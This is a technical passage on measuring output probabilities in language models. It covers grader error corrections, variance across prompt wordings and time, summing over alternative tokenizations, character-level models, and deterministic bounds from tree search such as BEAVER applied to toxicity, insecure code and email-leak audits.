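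When an event is rare, false positives cause most of the bias in its measured rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, shows that their contribution to the relative bias grows as $f/P$, the false-positive rate divided by the true rate. In the example this ratio is 10. If the grader caught only half of the harmful replies, the measured rate would fall only from 11 to 10.5 in 10,000.

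Counting requests that produce at least one flagged reply makes the problem worse. With the 10,000 replies per request that Angell and colleagues drew, a false-positive rate of just 1 in 10,000 would produce at least one false flag for 63% of requests. They found at least one flagged reply for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so the classifier's false-positive rate was probably lower on that model. If the rate was the same for every request, it cannot have been much above 1 in 50,000.

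An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the equation for $P$:

$$P = \frac{R-f}{s-f}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates $s$ and $f$ from replies that people have labelled, and derives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. In the example, the correction recovers 1 in 10,000, but only if the auditor knows $f$ very precisely. If the auditor estimates $f$ as 1.1 in 1,000 when it is actually 1 in 1,000, the corrected rate falls to about zero.

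That precision takes many labels. People would have to check about 100,000 harmless replies to estimate $f$ with a standard error of 1 in 10,000, which is still as large as the rate the auditor wants to measure. Reducing the error to a tenth of that rate would take ten million labels. The correction is therefore much more practical for common events than for rare ones.

The correction can fail even for common events if there are too few labels. In a study of made-up recommendations, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate for a film catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The grader's error rate also varied from 2.3% on the film catalogue to 21.8% on Amazon products, so error rates measured on one kind of output may not hold for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*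 (2026) raises the same concern about reusing one set of labels for several models, which assumes that the grader makes the same errors on all of them. The correction also becomes unstable when $s$ is close to $f$, because the denominator is then near zero.

The rule of three is unreliable when the grader misses hits. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that missed most failures by agents handling customer transactions, and argues that a reported rate of zero from such a judge sets no limit on the true rate without independent human data. If the judge reliably flagged a fifth of all failing replies, no flags in 100,000 replies would still put the true rate below 15 in 100,000, compared with 3 in 100,000 for a judge that misses nothing. But the one-in-five figure is the share of failure patterns that the judge recognized, not the share of individual failures. A judge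 that never recognizes a certain pattern will report zero for it however often it occurs.

When flags are rare, having people reread every flagged reply is often easier than correcting the rate statistically. In the example with a million replies, they would read about 1,100 and find that about 100 were harmful. This removes the false positives without estimating $f$. If the grader misses hits, the count will still be too low, and people would also need to check some unflagged replies to find them.

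### Repeated queries, wordings and days

The binomial formulas also assume that all samples are independent draws with the same probability. If a server stores its replies and returns each one ten times, 1,000 records contain only 100 independent draws, and the rule of three gives a limit of 3% instead of 0.3%.

Different wordings of a question cause a less obvious problem. Imagine that the event has probability 0.02 under half of all possible wordings and 0 under the other half, for an average of 0.01. An auditor picks ten wordings at random and draws 1,000 replies to each. The binomial formula for 10,000 samples gives a standard error of 0.001. But the average also depends on which wordings the auditor happened to pick, and this raises the actual standard error to about 0.0033. With $K$ wordings and $m$ replies to each, the variance of the average is

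$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{Km}$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the event probability between wordings and $\sigma_r^2$ is the average variance between replies to the same wording. More replies per wording shrink only the second term. Spreading the same 10,000 replies over 100 wordings would bring the standard error down to 0.0014.

The UK's AI Security Institute developed HiBayES, a statistical framework for data like this, where repetitions are grouped by question and questions by subject area. The Institute warns that common methods do not systematically track uncertainty across these levels. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) likewise recommend explicit models that split the variance into its sources.

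*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, September 2026) is a protocol that applies the idea to chatbots' brand recommendations by repeating queries. It separates the variation due to random sampling, wording, model, and changes of version or over time. The paper's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, from five to 20 depending on the purpose. A corrected version withdrew these recommendations because the analysis behind them had used synthetic data instead of the study's own.

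The corrected protocol starts with a pilot of about ten runs per question. The pilot provides two variances, $\sigma_q^2$ between questions and $\sigma_r^2$ between runs of the same question. With $n$ runs, the reliability of the averages is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_r^2/n}$$

A reliability of 0.8 therefore requires $n = 4\sigma_r^2/\sigma_q^2$. For 250 different questions put to three models, one run was enough. For five versions of one question put to Gemini, the formula gave 56 runs, with an uncertainty range that started at 19 and had no finite upper limit. The average results for the five versions differed so little that the differences were barely detectable in the pilot.

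Reliability in this sense describes how well the averages distinguish one question from another, not how precisely the auditor knows a probability. A single run would nearly always miss an event with a probability of 0.01. Comparing two prompts also takes more runs. In Żatuchin's simulations, one standard test detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time with five runs of each prompt, and it took 15 to 25 runs to reach 80%.

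Żatuchin also argues that repeated replies are not independent, partly because each token depends on the tokens before it. That reason is unconvincing, since dependence within a reply does not make separate replies dependent on each other. A shared wording or a change in the service during the study is a better reason to doubt that replies are independent. He heads a company that sells a product based on the protocol, and all five original datasets are his. But the reliability formula was also accurate in 37 of 39 predictions on three datasets from other teams.

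The protocol checks for changes over time by comparing earlier replies with later ones. Żatuchin's own test covered only 36 minutes and found no clear change. In an independent dataset of 100 rounds of political questions to ChatGPT, one test found a shift in 16% of question-persona combinations. Another test flagged changes so often on neutral questions that he now recommends replacing it.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for changes over a longer period. They gave the same physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for nearly three months, and scored 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632, with no long-term trend. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, and their combined effect on the score had a range of up to 0.139.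 Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use cheaper methods of running the model when demand is high, but they did not test this directly.

The result comes from one problem and one model, and each ten-answer average was noisy, with a standard error of about 0.08. *Agents of Discovery* found fairly stable average results for GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend, but a test that short could easily miss a weekly rhythm. If such rhythms are common, a large sample drawn in one afternoon gives a precise estimate for that afternoon only. Spreading the samples over different hours and days gives a better estimate of the long-run rate. To compare two models or prompts, the auditor can alternate between them so that both run under the same conditions.

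## Adding up the token sequences that spell the same text

An auditor who counts how often a text appears in a sample is estimating its string probability, which is the total probability of all token sequences that spell it. A single forward pass gives the probability of only one of these sequences.

### Canonical and alternative tokenizations

Most current models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding, which Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* The method starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. To tokenize a new text, the software splits it into characters and applies the same merges in order of priority. This always produces the same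 token sequence for a given text, which is called the canonical tokenization.

The shorter tokens stay in the vocabulary, so other sequences can spell the same text. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" also spell it, and 52 sequences do in all. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. Geh and colleagues calculate that Llama 2's vocabulary can spell the abstract of their paper in more than 10²⁶⁷ ways.

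Developers usually train models only on canonical tokenizations, so these get most of the probability. Every alternative still gets a little, because the softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a model replies "Tokens" through the canonical sequence with probability 0.0200 and through "Tok", "en", "s" with probability 0.0004, and the other sequences have negligible probability. The string's probability is then about 0.0204. Scoring only the canonical sequence gives 0.0200, which is a lower bound because the missing terms cannot be negative.

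Sampling includes the alternative token sequences automatically, since the software joins the tokens into text before anyone compares it. In 10,000 replies, the auditor should expect 204 copies of the word instead of 200. The standard error of that count is about 14, so the difference would be too small to detect. The auditor would need about 500,000 replies for the difference to be twice the standard error.

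### Why the exact sum is hard to compute

The string probability of a text $s$, also called its marginal probability, is the sum

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_{v \,\text{spells}\, s} p(v \mid x)$$

over all token sequences $v$ that spell it. If each token depended only on the one before it, this sum would be easy. Software could move through the text from left to right and combine all partial tokenizations that end with the same token at the same place. In a language model, each probability depends on the whole sequence so far, including how it divides earlier words, so partial tokenizations have to stay separate.

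Geh and colleagues prove that computing the sum is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No efficient general method is known for such counting. They prove this by showing that a program for computing string probabilities could also solve #3-SAT, the problem of counting the ways to make $n$ variables true or false so that they meet all $K$ conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

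The proof turns the puzzle into a text made of $n$ copies of "abc" followed by $K$ copies of "d". The vocabulary is "a", "bc", "ab", "c" and "d", so each "abc" can split either into "a" and "bc", which stands for true, or into "ab" and "c", which stands for false. Each tokenization of the text stands for one assignment. The model in the proof gives each "d" a probability close to 1 if the assignment meets the corresponding condition, and close to 0 otherwise. Every solution adds about 0.405ⁿ to the string probability, and the other assignments add almost nothing. Dividing the string probability by 0.405ⁿ and rounding gives the number of solutions. For example, with three variables and five solutions, each solution adds about 0.066, and the string probability is about 0.33.

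This model is artificial, and the result concerns the worst case. It makes it very unlikely that a fast exact method works for all models and texts, but it does not rule out good estimates for ordinary text. Very short texts are manageable, since GPT-2's vocabulary has only 78 ways to spell "Hello, world".

### Sampling only tokenizations that fit

An analyst can estimate the sum by sampling from the model while constraining it to spell the text. At each step, the software removes every token that does not fit the next characters, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and draws a token. The constraint changes how often each tokenization comes up. To correct for this, the analyst divides each drawn sequence's probability under the model by the probability of drawing it and averages the results, which is a form of importance sampling. Sampling without the constraint and counting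 the matches would also estimate the sum, but for most texts almost no outputs would match.

A small example shows what can go wrong. A model's first token is "no" (probability 0.50), "not" (0.20), "yes" (0.20) or "n" (0.10). After "no", the next token is "t" with probability 0.02. After "n", the next token is "o" with probability 0.60, and the one after that is "t" with probability 0.10. No other token sequences spell "not".

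| Tokenization of "not" | Probability under the model | Probability of drawing it | Estimate from this draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.800 |
| "no", "t" | 0.010 | 0.625 | 0.016 |
| "n", "o", "t" | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.048 |

The string probability is 0.216. The constrained sampler picks the first token without accounting for what has to follow, so it starts with "no" 62.5% of the time, although sequences that start that way contribute less than 5% of the total. The estimate is right on average, but three draws out of four give a value below 0.05 and the fourth gives 0.8. With few draws, such estimates are usually too low and occasionally far too high. Scoring the canonical sequence exactly and sampling only the alternatives removes much of this problem, because the largest term is then exact.

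### How much the alternatives add

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that canonical scores depend on the tokenizer's choices as well as the model's quality, so a model looks worse than it is when its tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word badly. They trained a Transformer-XL, an older type of language model, on English and German news, and combined 128 tokenizations of each test document. On unseen English news, this lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average negative logprob per word, where lower is better) only from 22.62 to 22.56. On abstracts of scientific papers, which were unlike the training data, perplexity fell by up to 1.9%.

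Only about five of the 128 tokenizations contributed much to the result for the abstracts. One reason may be that the model gave repeated words much lower probability when their tokenization changed. On the unseen news, a repeated word had an average negative logprob of 2.6 if it was tokenized the same way as before and 16.7 if it was tokenized differently.

In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) developed an estimator that works with any tokenizer. It divides a text into blocks, mostly single words, lists up to 128 tokenizations of each block, and samples one in proportion to its probability given the tokenizations already chosen for earlier blocks. Sampling a block at a time takes more of the upcoming text into account than sampling a token at a time. The researchers tested GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM with 30 sampled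 tokenizations per text, and found that summing over tokenizations usually improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%.

A 0.5% gap in log-likelihood can mean a larger gap in probability. In the "Tokens" example, the logprob rises from −3.912 to −3.892, a change of 0.5%, while the probability rises by 2%. The effect multiplies over a long text. The last column of the table converts Chirkova and colleagues' average gap in bits per character into a ratio of probabilities.

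| Model | Text | Gap in log-likelihood | String probability divided by canonical, per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | French | 0.10% | about 1.7 |
| GPT-2 | News | 0.30% | about 7 |
| GPT-2 | Wikipedia | 0.45% | about 32 |
| BLOOM | C++ code | 0.98% | about 60 |
| BLOOM | Basque | 1.31% | about 80,000 |
| GPT-2 | Transcribed speeches | 1.99% | about 1.4 million |

These ratios can be so large because any particular text of 1,000 characters is extremely improbable. For a likely output, the ratio is limited because the string probability cannot exceed 1. The *Gatsby* passage has a canonical probability of 0.1431, so adding its other token sequences could raise that by at most a factor of seven. Scoring only the canonical sequence therefore causes little error in a study of likely outputs, but it can make comparisons of absolute probabilities for long, unfamiliar texts very inaccurate.

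The gap came mostly from long and rare words. For 90% of the blocks in Wikipedia text, Chirkova and colleagues' sampler gave the canonical tokenization a probability above 0.999. This probability was below 0.5 for 0.7% of blocks, such as "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic".

Geh and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mamba 130M. For answers to a set of science questions, the estimated string probability was never meaningfully higher than the probability of the canonical tokenization. Some rare words were exceptions. Gemma's canonical tokenization of "tongueless" has 47% of the word's probability, while the more natural split into "tongue" and "less" has 52%. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical sequence has only 0.04% of the total, so scoring only that sequence underestimates the word's probability by a factor of about 2,500.

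They also let the models generate text freely and found that longer outputs were less likely to be canonical throughout. Most of the non-canonical outputs were in code or in languages other than English. An analyst who saves only the text of such an output and tokenizes it again may score a token sequence that the model did not generate.

Geh and colleagues then tested whether the alternatives help a model choose between answers. They gave separate weights to the canonical sequence and the alternatives, tuned the weights on held-out questions, and raised Llama 2's accuracy on the science questions from 30.8% to 34.0%. The best setting put 98% of the weight on the alternatives, far from their share of the string probability. The gain is evidence that alternative tokenizations carry some information about which answer is right, but it doesn't show that the model writes them often. On another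 test, Mamba's accuracy fell from 32.4% to 31.6%.

Results from newer models support this idea less. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) ranked answers using only the alternative token sequences. Gemma 3 27B answered 93.4% of questions correctly on one science test with canonical scores, but at most 81.1% with the alternatives. Both Llama 2 models they tested did better with the alternatives on medical questions, though each test had only 250 questions. Because these rankings leave out the canonical sequence, they do not show how well the full string probability would perform.

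The main contribution of Pohl and colleagues is a cheaper estimator. Drawing a tokenization from a constrained model takes one forward pass per token, while scoring a finished one takes a single pass. They therefore avoid generation altogether:

1. Start from the canonical sequence and list every variant in which one token is replaced by two shorter ones.
2. Add a random selection of other short tokenizations, with no repeats.
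3. Score all of these sequences with the model and add up their probabilities.
4. Add the canonical probability to get the estimate for the whole string.

The first step relies on their observation that much of the remaining probability belongs to sequences close to the canonical one. In the "not" example, the only such variant is "no" followed by "t", and including it raises the total from 0.200 to 0.210. Because the sequences are all different, the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the string probability, and each further sequence can only improve it.

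With 1,000 tokenizations per text for both methods, importance sampling gave a value below this bound in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and task, so those estimates were certainly too low. The estimator can still be right on average, because a few very high values can balance many low ones, as in the "not" example. The new method was also 1.4 to 36.5 times faster on the question sets, with the largest gains for Gemma 3 27B. Its result is still too low by an unknown amount, so it suits an analyst who needs a safe minimum better than one who needs an unbiased estimate.

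### Prompts that end in the wrong place

Alternative tokenizations can make a large difference at the end of a prompt. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* gives the example of GPT-2 completing "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The next token is " one", including the leading space, with probability 0.98, and greedy decoding completes the proverb about the one-eyed man. If a space is added to the end of the prompt, the probability that "one" comes next falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the model continues with "ills of the world".

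In GPT-2's vocabulary, a space usually belongs to the word that follows it. The canonical tokenization of the proverb therefore contains the single token " one", and a separate space token followed by "one" hardly ever appeared in training. The extra space forces an alternative tokenization, to which the model assigns a very low probability.

The same error can affect exact scoring. If the prompt is "Answer: " with a final space and the answer is "no", the score may be far lower than for "Answer:" followed by " no", although the combined text is identical. According to *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025), avoiding this bias requires that the prompt's tokens followed by the answer's tokens equal the tokens of the joined text. An analyst can check this by tokenizing the prompt and answer separately and then together. Moving the space from the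 prompt to the answer often solves the problem.

A common remedy for prompts is token healing, in which the software removes the prompt's last token and requires the next one to begin with the removed characters. In the proverb, it removes the extra space, and " one" becomes available again. But the problem can start before the last token. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l", and the model continues it as "Hello, worlwide". Removing "l" leaves " wor", after which "l" is again the most likely token that fits. The software would have to go back two tokens to reach " world".

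### The probability of a word

Leading spaces also make the probability of a single word harder to compute. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of "mark" after "She saw the". The token " mark" can be the whole word or the beginning of "marker", and only the next token determines which. The probability of the token alone therefore includes the probability of longer words that start with that token.

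The correction uses the tokens that begin a new word. Let $c$ be the tokens of "She saw the", $w$ the token " mark", and $B$ the set of all tokens that begin a new word, together with the end token. The probability of the word is

$$p(\text{mark} \mid \text{She saw the}) = p(w \mid c) \times \frac{\sum_{b \in B} p(b \mid c, w)}{\sum_{b \in B} p(b \mid c)}$$

The numerator is the probability that "mark" ends there. The denominator is the probability that "the" was already a complete word, which we assume in asking the question. If the token " mark" has a probability of 0.010, the numerator is 0.60, and the denominator is 0.96, then the word has a probability of 0.010 × 0.60 / 0.96 = 0.00625. The forward pass has already computed the distributions needed for both sums, so the correction doesn't require running the model again.

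Pimentel and Meister found that many linguistic studies had left out this correction. They repeated two kinds of analysis, one on how long people take to read each word and one on why some words are longer than others. The earlier conclusions held, but the measured values changed. In the reading analysis, the corrected probabilities predicted reading times slightly better, and the improvement was statistically significant with the results for all models combined.

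Tokenizers that mark the end of a word instead of its beginning mostly avoid the problem. With the more common kind, which marks the beginning, it can also affect audits of short answers. If the token "No" can also begin "Nope", its probability may overstate how often the model answers with the word "No".

### Converting a token model into a character model

All these boundary problems disappear if the analyst works with probabilities of characters. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* derives these from an ordinary token model. The central idea is the covering of a string, which is the set of token sequences that reach or pass the end of the string with their last token, but not before. The probabilities of these sequences add up to the probability that the output begins with the string. The algorithm builds the covering one character at a time:

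1. Start with an empty sequence, which has a probability of 1.
2. Look at the next character of the string. If a sequence already extends past this point, keep it only if it has the right character there.
3. If a sequence ends exactly at this point, extend it with every token that begins with the right character, and multiply the probabilities.
4. Keep only the most probable sequences, and return to step 2 until the string is complete.
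5. Add up the probabilities of the remaining sequences.
6. To get the probability of a particular next character, repeat the calculation with that character added to the string, and divide the new total by the old one.

In the small model with "no" and "not", the covering of "no" contains "no" (0.50), "not" (0.20), and "n" followed by "o" (0.06), which total 0.76. The covering of "not" totals 0.216. The probability that "t" comes after the characters "no" is therefore 0.216 / 0.76, or about 0.28. An analyst who gave the model the token "no" and looked up the probability of "t" as the next token would get 0.02, because that leaves out the replies in which "not" is a single token.

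The software can also use the covering to continue any prompt correctly. It draws one sequence from the covering in proportion to its probability, and the model generates text from there. For "Hello, worl", the full covering under GPT-2 has 36,608 sequences, but the one that ends in " world" has 98.2% of the probability, so the spelling mistake becomes very unlikely.

Without step 4, the number of sequences can grow exponentially. Dropping the less probable ones makes the totals slightly too low, so a ratio of two totals can be too high or too low. In tests on four models, the error changed little once the algorithm kept at least eight groups of sequences. Llama 3.1 8B processed about 27 bytes per second on one GPU with eight groups and about three with 128. A model trained on varied tokenizations would probably need more groups, because it would spread its probability more evenly across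 sequences.

*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to any smaller vocabulary. In its example, a model over binary digits has the tokens "0", "1", "00" and "001", and the tokenizer always takes the longest match. If "001" is removed, a text that starts with 001 begins with the token "00" instead. The new model's probability of starting with "00" is therefore the sum of the old probabilities of "00" and "001". Reducing the vocabulary to single bytes gives a byte-level model.

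The character-level tests also produced the largest reported gap between string and canonical probabilities. On the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set, including alternative tokenizations reduced bits per byte by 16% to 19% for Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama, and phi-4. Chirkova and colleagues had found a gap of only 0.45% for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* attributes the improvement partly to the fact that the canonical sequence is often not the most likely one, but Geh and colleagues found such cases to be rare in English.

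The algorithm achieved almost all of the improvement with two groups of sequences, so a small number of alternatives must account for it. With only 4,000 bytes of text, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the newer models, the choice of text or the way the canonical baseline handles that text. Until larger tests are done, the older figure of 0.5% is not a safe assumption for a current model. An analyst who needs the probability of a long text should score a sample of similar texts both ways.

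## Bounding the probability of a set of outputs by search

Adding up the probabilities of distinct token sequences gives a lower bound on the probability of any event, such as "the reply contains an insult", just as it does for a string. A program can search the model's possible outputs, likely ones first, and add up the exact probabilities of those that belong to the event. The total is a deterministic bound, which means that, unlike a confidence interval, it holds with certainty for the computed probabilities.

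### Too many outputs to list

A model's possible outputs form a tree. The prompt is the root, every possible next token is a branch, and each path from the root is an output. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^T$ paths of length $T$. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10²²⁵ possible sequences of 50 tokens.

A set can be too large to score in full even if it contains only the 50-token texts that differ from a given passage in at most two tokens. Changing one token gives 50 × 31,999 texts, or about 1.6 million. Changing two gives 1,225 pairs of positions times 31,999², or about 1.25 trillion. Scoring them all at the speed of the Pythia 2.8B test on four GPUs would take roughly 950 years. In their study of near-verbatim copying, Cooper and colleagues prove that allowing insertions and deletions cannot make the set smaller.

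Almost all of these texts, such as a famous passage with "jazz" in place of "the", have a negligible probability. The probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can have a probability above 0.001. If those sequences account for most of the total probability, a search can find them and ignore the rest.

### Bounds from part of the tree

In the small yes-or-no model, one forward pass gives the probabilities of the first token: 0.90 for "Yes", 0.08 for "No" and 0.02 for "Well". Suppose the first "yes" or "no" in a reply determines the answer. Then replies that start with "No" count toward the event "the answer is no", replies that start with "Yes" don't, and replies that start with "Well" could go either way. The probability of the event is therefore between 0.08 and 0.10. A second pass expands "Well" into "Well yes" and "Well no", each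 with probability 0.01, so the event has probability 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09.

The probability that is still open is the unresolved mass, $U$. If $P_L$ is the total probability of the outputs known to belong to the event, then

$$P_L \le P \le P_L + U$$

The bounds are valid at every stage of the search, so the analyst can stop at any time. If the unresolved mass is large, however, the bounds may be too far apart to be useful.

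### BEAVER

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that applies this method to real models. BEAVER bounds the probability that a reply satisfies some requirement, such as containing no insecure code. It stores the outputs it has explored in a prefix tree, where outputs that begin with the same tokens share a path. Each leaf is satisfying, violating or unresolved. An unresolved leaf is an unfinished output, or a finished one that the grader has not yet checked.

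1. Start with the empty output, which has a probability of 1. The bounds are 0 and 1.
2. Pick the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
3. If the output is unfinished, run the model once and add a leaf for each possible next token, including the end token.
4. If the output is finished, let the grader label it. Add its probability to the lower bound if it satisfies the requirement, or subtract it from the upper bound if it violates it.
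5. Return to step 2, and stop when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the budget of forward passes runs out.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes a shell command when asked to list some files. A reply violates the requirement if it contains certain risky commands, including `rm`, which deletes files. The tolerance is 0.08.

| Forward pass | Output expanded | Its probability | Outputs graded before the next pass | Bounds |
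|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | none | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | `ls` | 0.60 | none | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.36 | `ls -la` (0.30) and `ls` (0.18) satisfy | 0.48 to 1 |
| 4 | `echo` | 0.15 | none | 0.48 to 1 |
| 5 | `rm` | 0.12 | none | 0.48 to 1 |
| 6 | `echo ~` | 0.10 | none | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `rm -rf` | 0.10 | `echo ~` (0.10) satisfies | 0.58 to 1 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | `rm -rf /home` (0.09) violates | 0.58 to 0.91 |

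The bounds move only when the grader labels an output, so several forward passes leave them unchanged. At the end, the unresolved mass of 0.33 consists of eight leaves, none with a probability above 0.08. Four of these are finished outputs that only need grading. Two contain `rm`, and grading them would lower the upper bound to 0.88 without another forward pass.

The search can be shorter when later text cannot undo a violation. In the toy example, any reply containing `rm` is a violation however it ends, so BEAVER can label it as soon as `rm` appears. The search then needs only five passes, and the upper bound falls to 0.83.

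Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always expanding the most probable leaf reaches a tolerance $\epsilon$ in the fewest forward passes. Adding a token never makes a sequence more probable, so every partial output with probability above $\epsilon$ has a parent that is also above $\epsilon$. Any method that reaches the tolerance must expand all of these partial outputs, and BEAVER expands no others. There are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ of them at each length, so replies of up to 32 tokens with a tolerance of 0.001 take fewer than 32,000 passes.

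BEAVER's search does not always give the narrowest bounds for a given number of passes. Suppose one partial output has a probability of 0.3 and can continue in thousands of ways, while another has a probability of 0.2 and always ends at the next token. BEAVER expands the more probable one first, although expanding the other would immediately shrink the unresolved mass by 0.2. The proof also covers only methods that expand one partial output per pass, whereas teacher forcing can expand every partial output along a known path in a single pass.

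Adding a leaf for each of 150,000 tokens at every step would take too much memory. In the main experiments, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens, or fewer if a smaller set covers 99% of the probability. It counts everything it drops as unresolved, so the bounds still hold for the full distribution. The dropped part averaged about 2% of the probability on the tasks with longer replies.

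### How many prompts the search could decide

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The three tasks measured toxic text, insecure code and leaks of real email addresses. The 300 prompts for each task came from sets designed to provoke violations, so the results do not describe ordinary use. The budget per prompt was 500 forward passes for the email task, with a tolerance of 0.01, and 2,500 for the other two tasks, with a tolerance of 0.001.

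They called a prompt risky if the bounds proved that the probability of a violation was above 10%, and safe if they proved it was at most 10%. All other prompts stayed undecided. For comparison, they ran a verifier that samples complete replies and also keeps deterministic bounds. It computes the exact probability of each new reply and adds it to the lower bound or subtracts it from the upper bound. The table combines the results for the five models, with 1,500 cases per task.

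| Task | Longest reply | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Undecided with the sampling verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 (6%) | 96 (6%) |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 (46%) | 889 (59%) |
| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 (21%) | 1,172 (78%) |

On toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling verifier did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code it certified only 1.2 times as many, and on email addresses the two methods did equally well, although sampling took 13 times as many passes. An email address is short and the model usually has only a few candidates, so a sampler keeps drawing the same replies, which uses more passes without improving its bounds.

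The figure of 7.6 depends heavily on requiring the sampler to produce bounds that hold with certainty. For Gemma 3 12B, the bounds on toxic text show that the average probability of a violation was at least 68%, so most replies to these prompts were toxic. But any one reply of 32 tokens has a tiny probability, and adding up a few dozen of them gives only a weak bound. The sampling verifier's upper bound on the probability of a non-toxic reply was still 0.954 on average. An ordinary Monte Carlo estimate would have settled many of these cases after a few samples. If three replies out of five are toxic, the lower end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is already 14.7%, above the 10% threshold. The figure is therefore little guide to how search compares with sampling when 95% confidence is enough.

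The toxicity grader probably also contributed to the difference. It counts a reply as toxic if any prefix of it is toxic, so BEAVER can label a whole branch of the tree toxic as soon as it reaches a toxic phrase. The sampling verifier, as Wadhwa and colleagues describe it, counts only the probability of each complete reply it draws.

The search took about two minutes per prompt on the two harder tasks. The researchers ran 32 prompts at once and finished all 300 in under 25 minutes, using one GPU, or two GPUs for the largest model. For toxic text, grading took 73% of the time because the grader checked every partial output in the tree.

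### The price of smaller gaps

Wadhwa and colleagues ran Qwen3 4B with lower tolerances and a much larger budget to see how much a longer search would help. The first four columns of the table give their results for insecure code. The last two show what ordinary sampling could do with the same number of passes, assuming 32-token replies and an event probability of 0.5, where the sampling error is largest.

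| Tolerance | Passes per prompt | Undecided prompts (of 300) | Average gap between bounds | Replies sampled with the same passes | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 176 | 0.39 | 7 | about 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 143 | 0.25 | 36 | about 0.3 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 99 | 0.15 | 191 | about 0.14 |

Search gives a narrower range than sampling when the budget is small, but sampling catches up as the budget grows. Every fivefold increase in passes cut the gap between the search bounds by a little over a third, while it cuts the width of a sampling interval by more than half. An auditor may prefer the search bounds even when the two are equally wide, because the bounds are certain and the interval is not.

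These bounds are too wide for rare events. To prove that a model gives a bad reply less than once in a million, a search has to resolve all but a millionth of the distribution. The longest search on insecure code left 15% of it unresolved. Three million samples without a bad reply would support the same claim with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

The gap depends heavily on decoding settings. The results above all use temperature 1 with no cut-off. When Wadhwa and colleagues applied a temperature of 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 to Qwen3 4B, the number of undecided prompts fell from 144 to 9 on insecure code and from 104 to 21 on toxic text. The average gap for insecure code fell from 0.248 to 0.011, and the search used about a quarter as many passes. These settings remove unlikely tokens and concentrate the probability on fewer replies, which makes the adjusted distribution much easier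 to bound for a product with fixed settings.

Random sampling is still useful for choosing the prompts. The 300 prompts for each task were a random sample from a larger set, so Wadhwa and colleagues could estimate the share of risky prompts in that set. On insecure code, 155 of the 300 prompts were shown to be risky for Llama 3.3 70B, which gives a 95% interval of 45.9% to 57.4%. Only the lower end bounds the true share, because some of the undecided prompts may also be risky.

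### Searching near a known text

Unlike BEAVER, a study of memorization starts from a known target text, and a simpler search can be enough. Cooper and colleagues introduced decoding-constrained beam search in March 2026 to measure near-verbatim extraction, where the output may differ from the training text by a few tokens. They count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and usually allow up to five.

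1. Give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage as the prompt.
2. Compute the next-token distribution after each partial output and apply the decoding settings, here top-k with *k* = 40.
3. Extend each partial output with each of its 40 possible next tokens, and update the probabilities.
4. Keep the 20 most probable partial outputs and drop the others.
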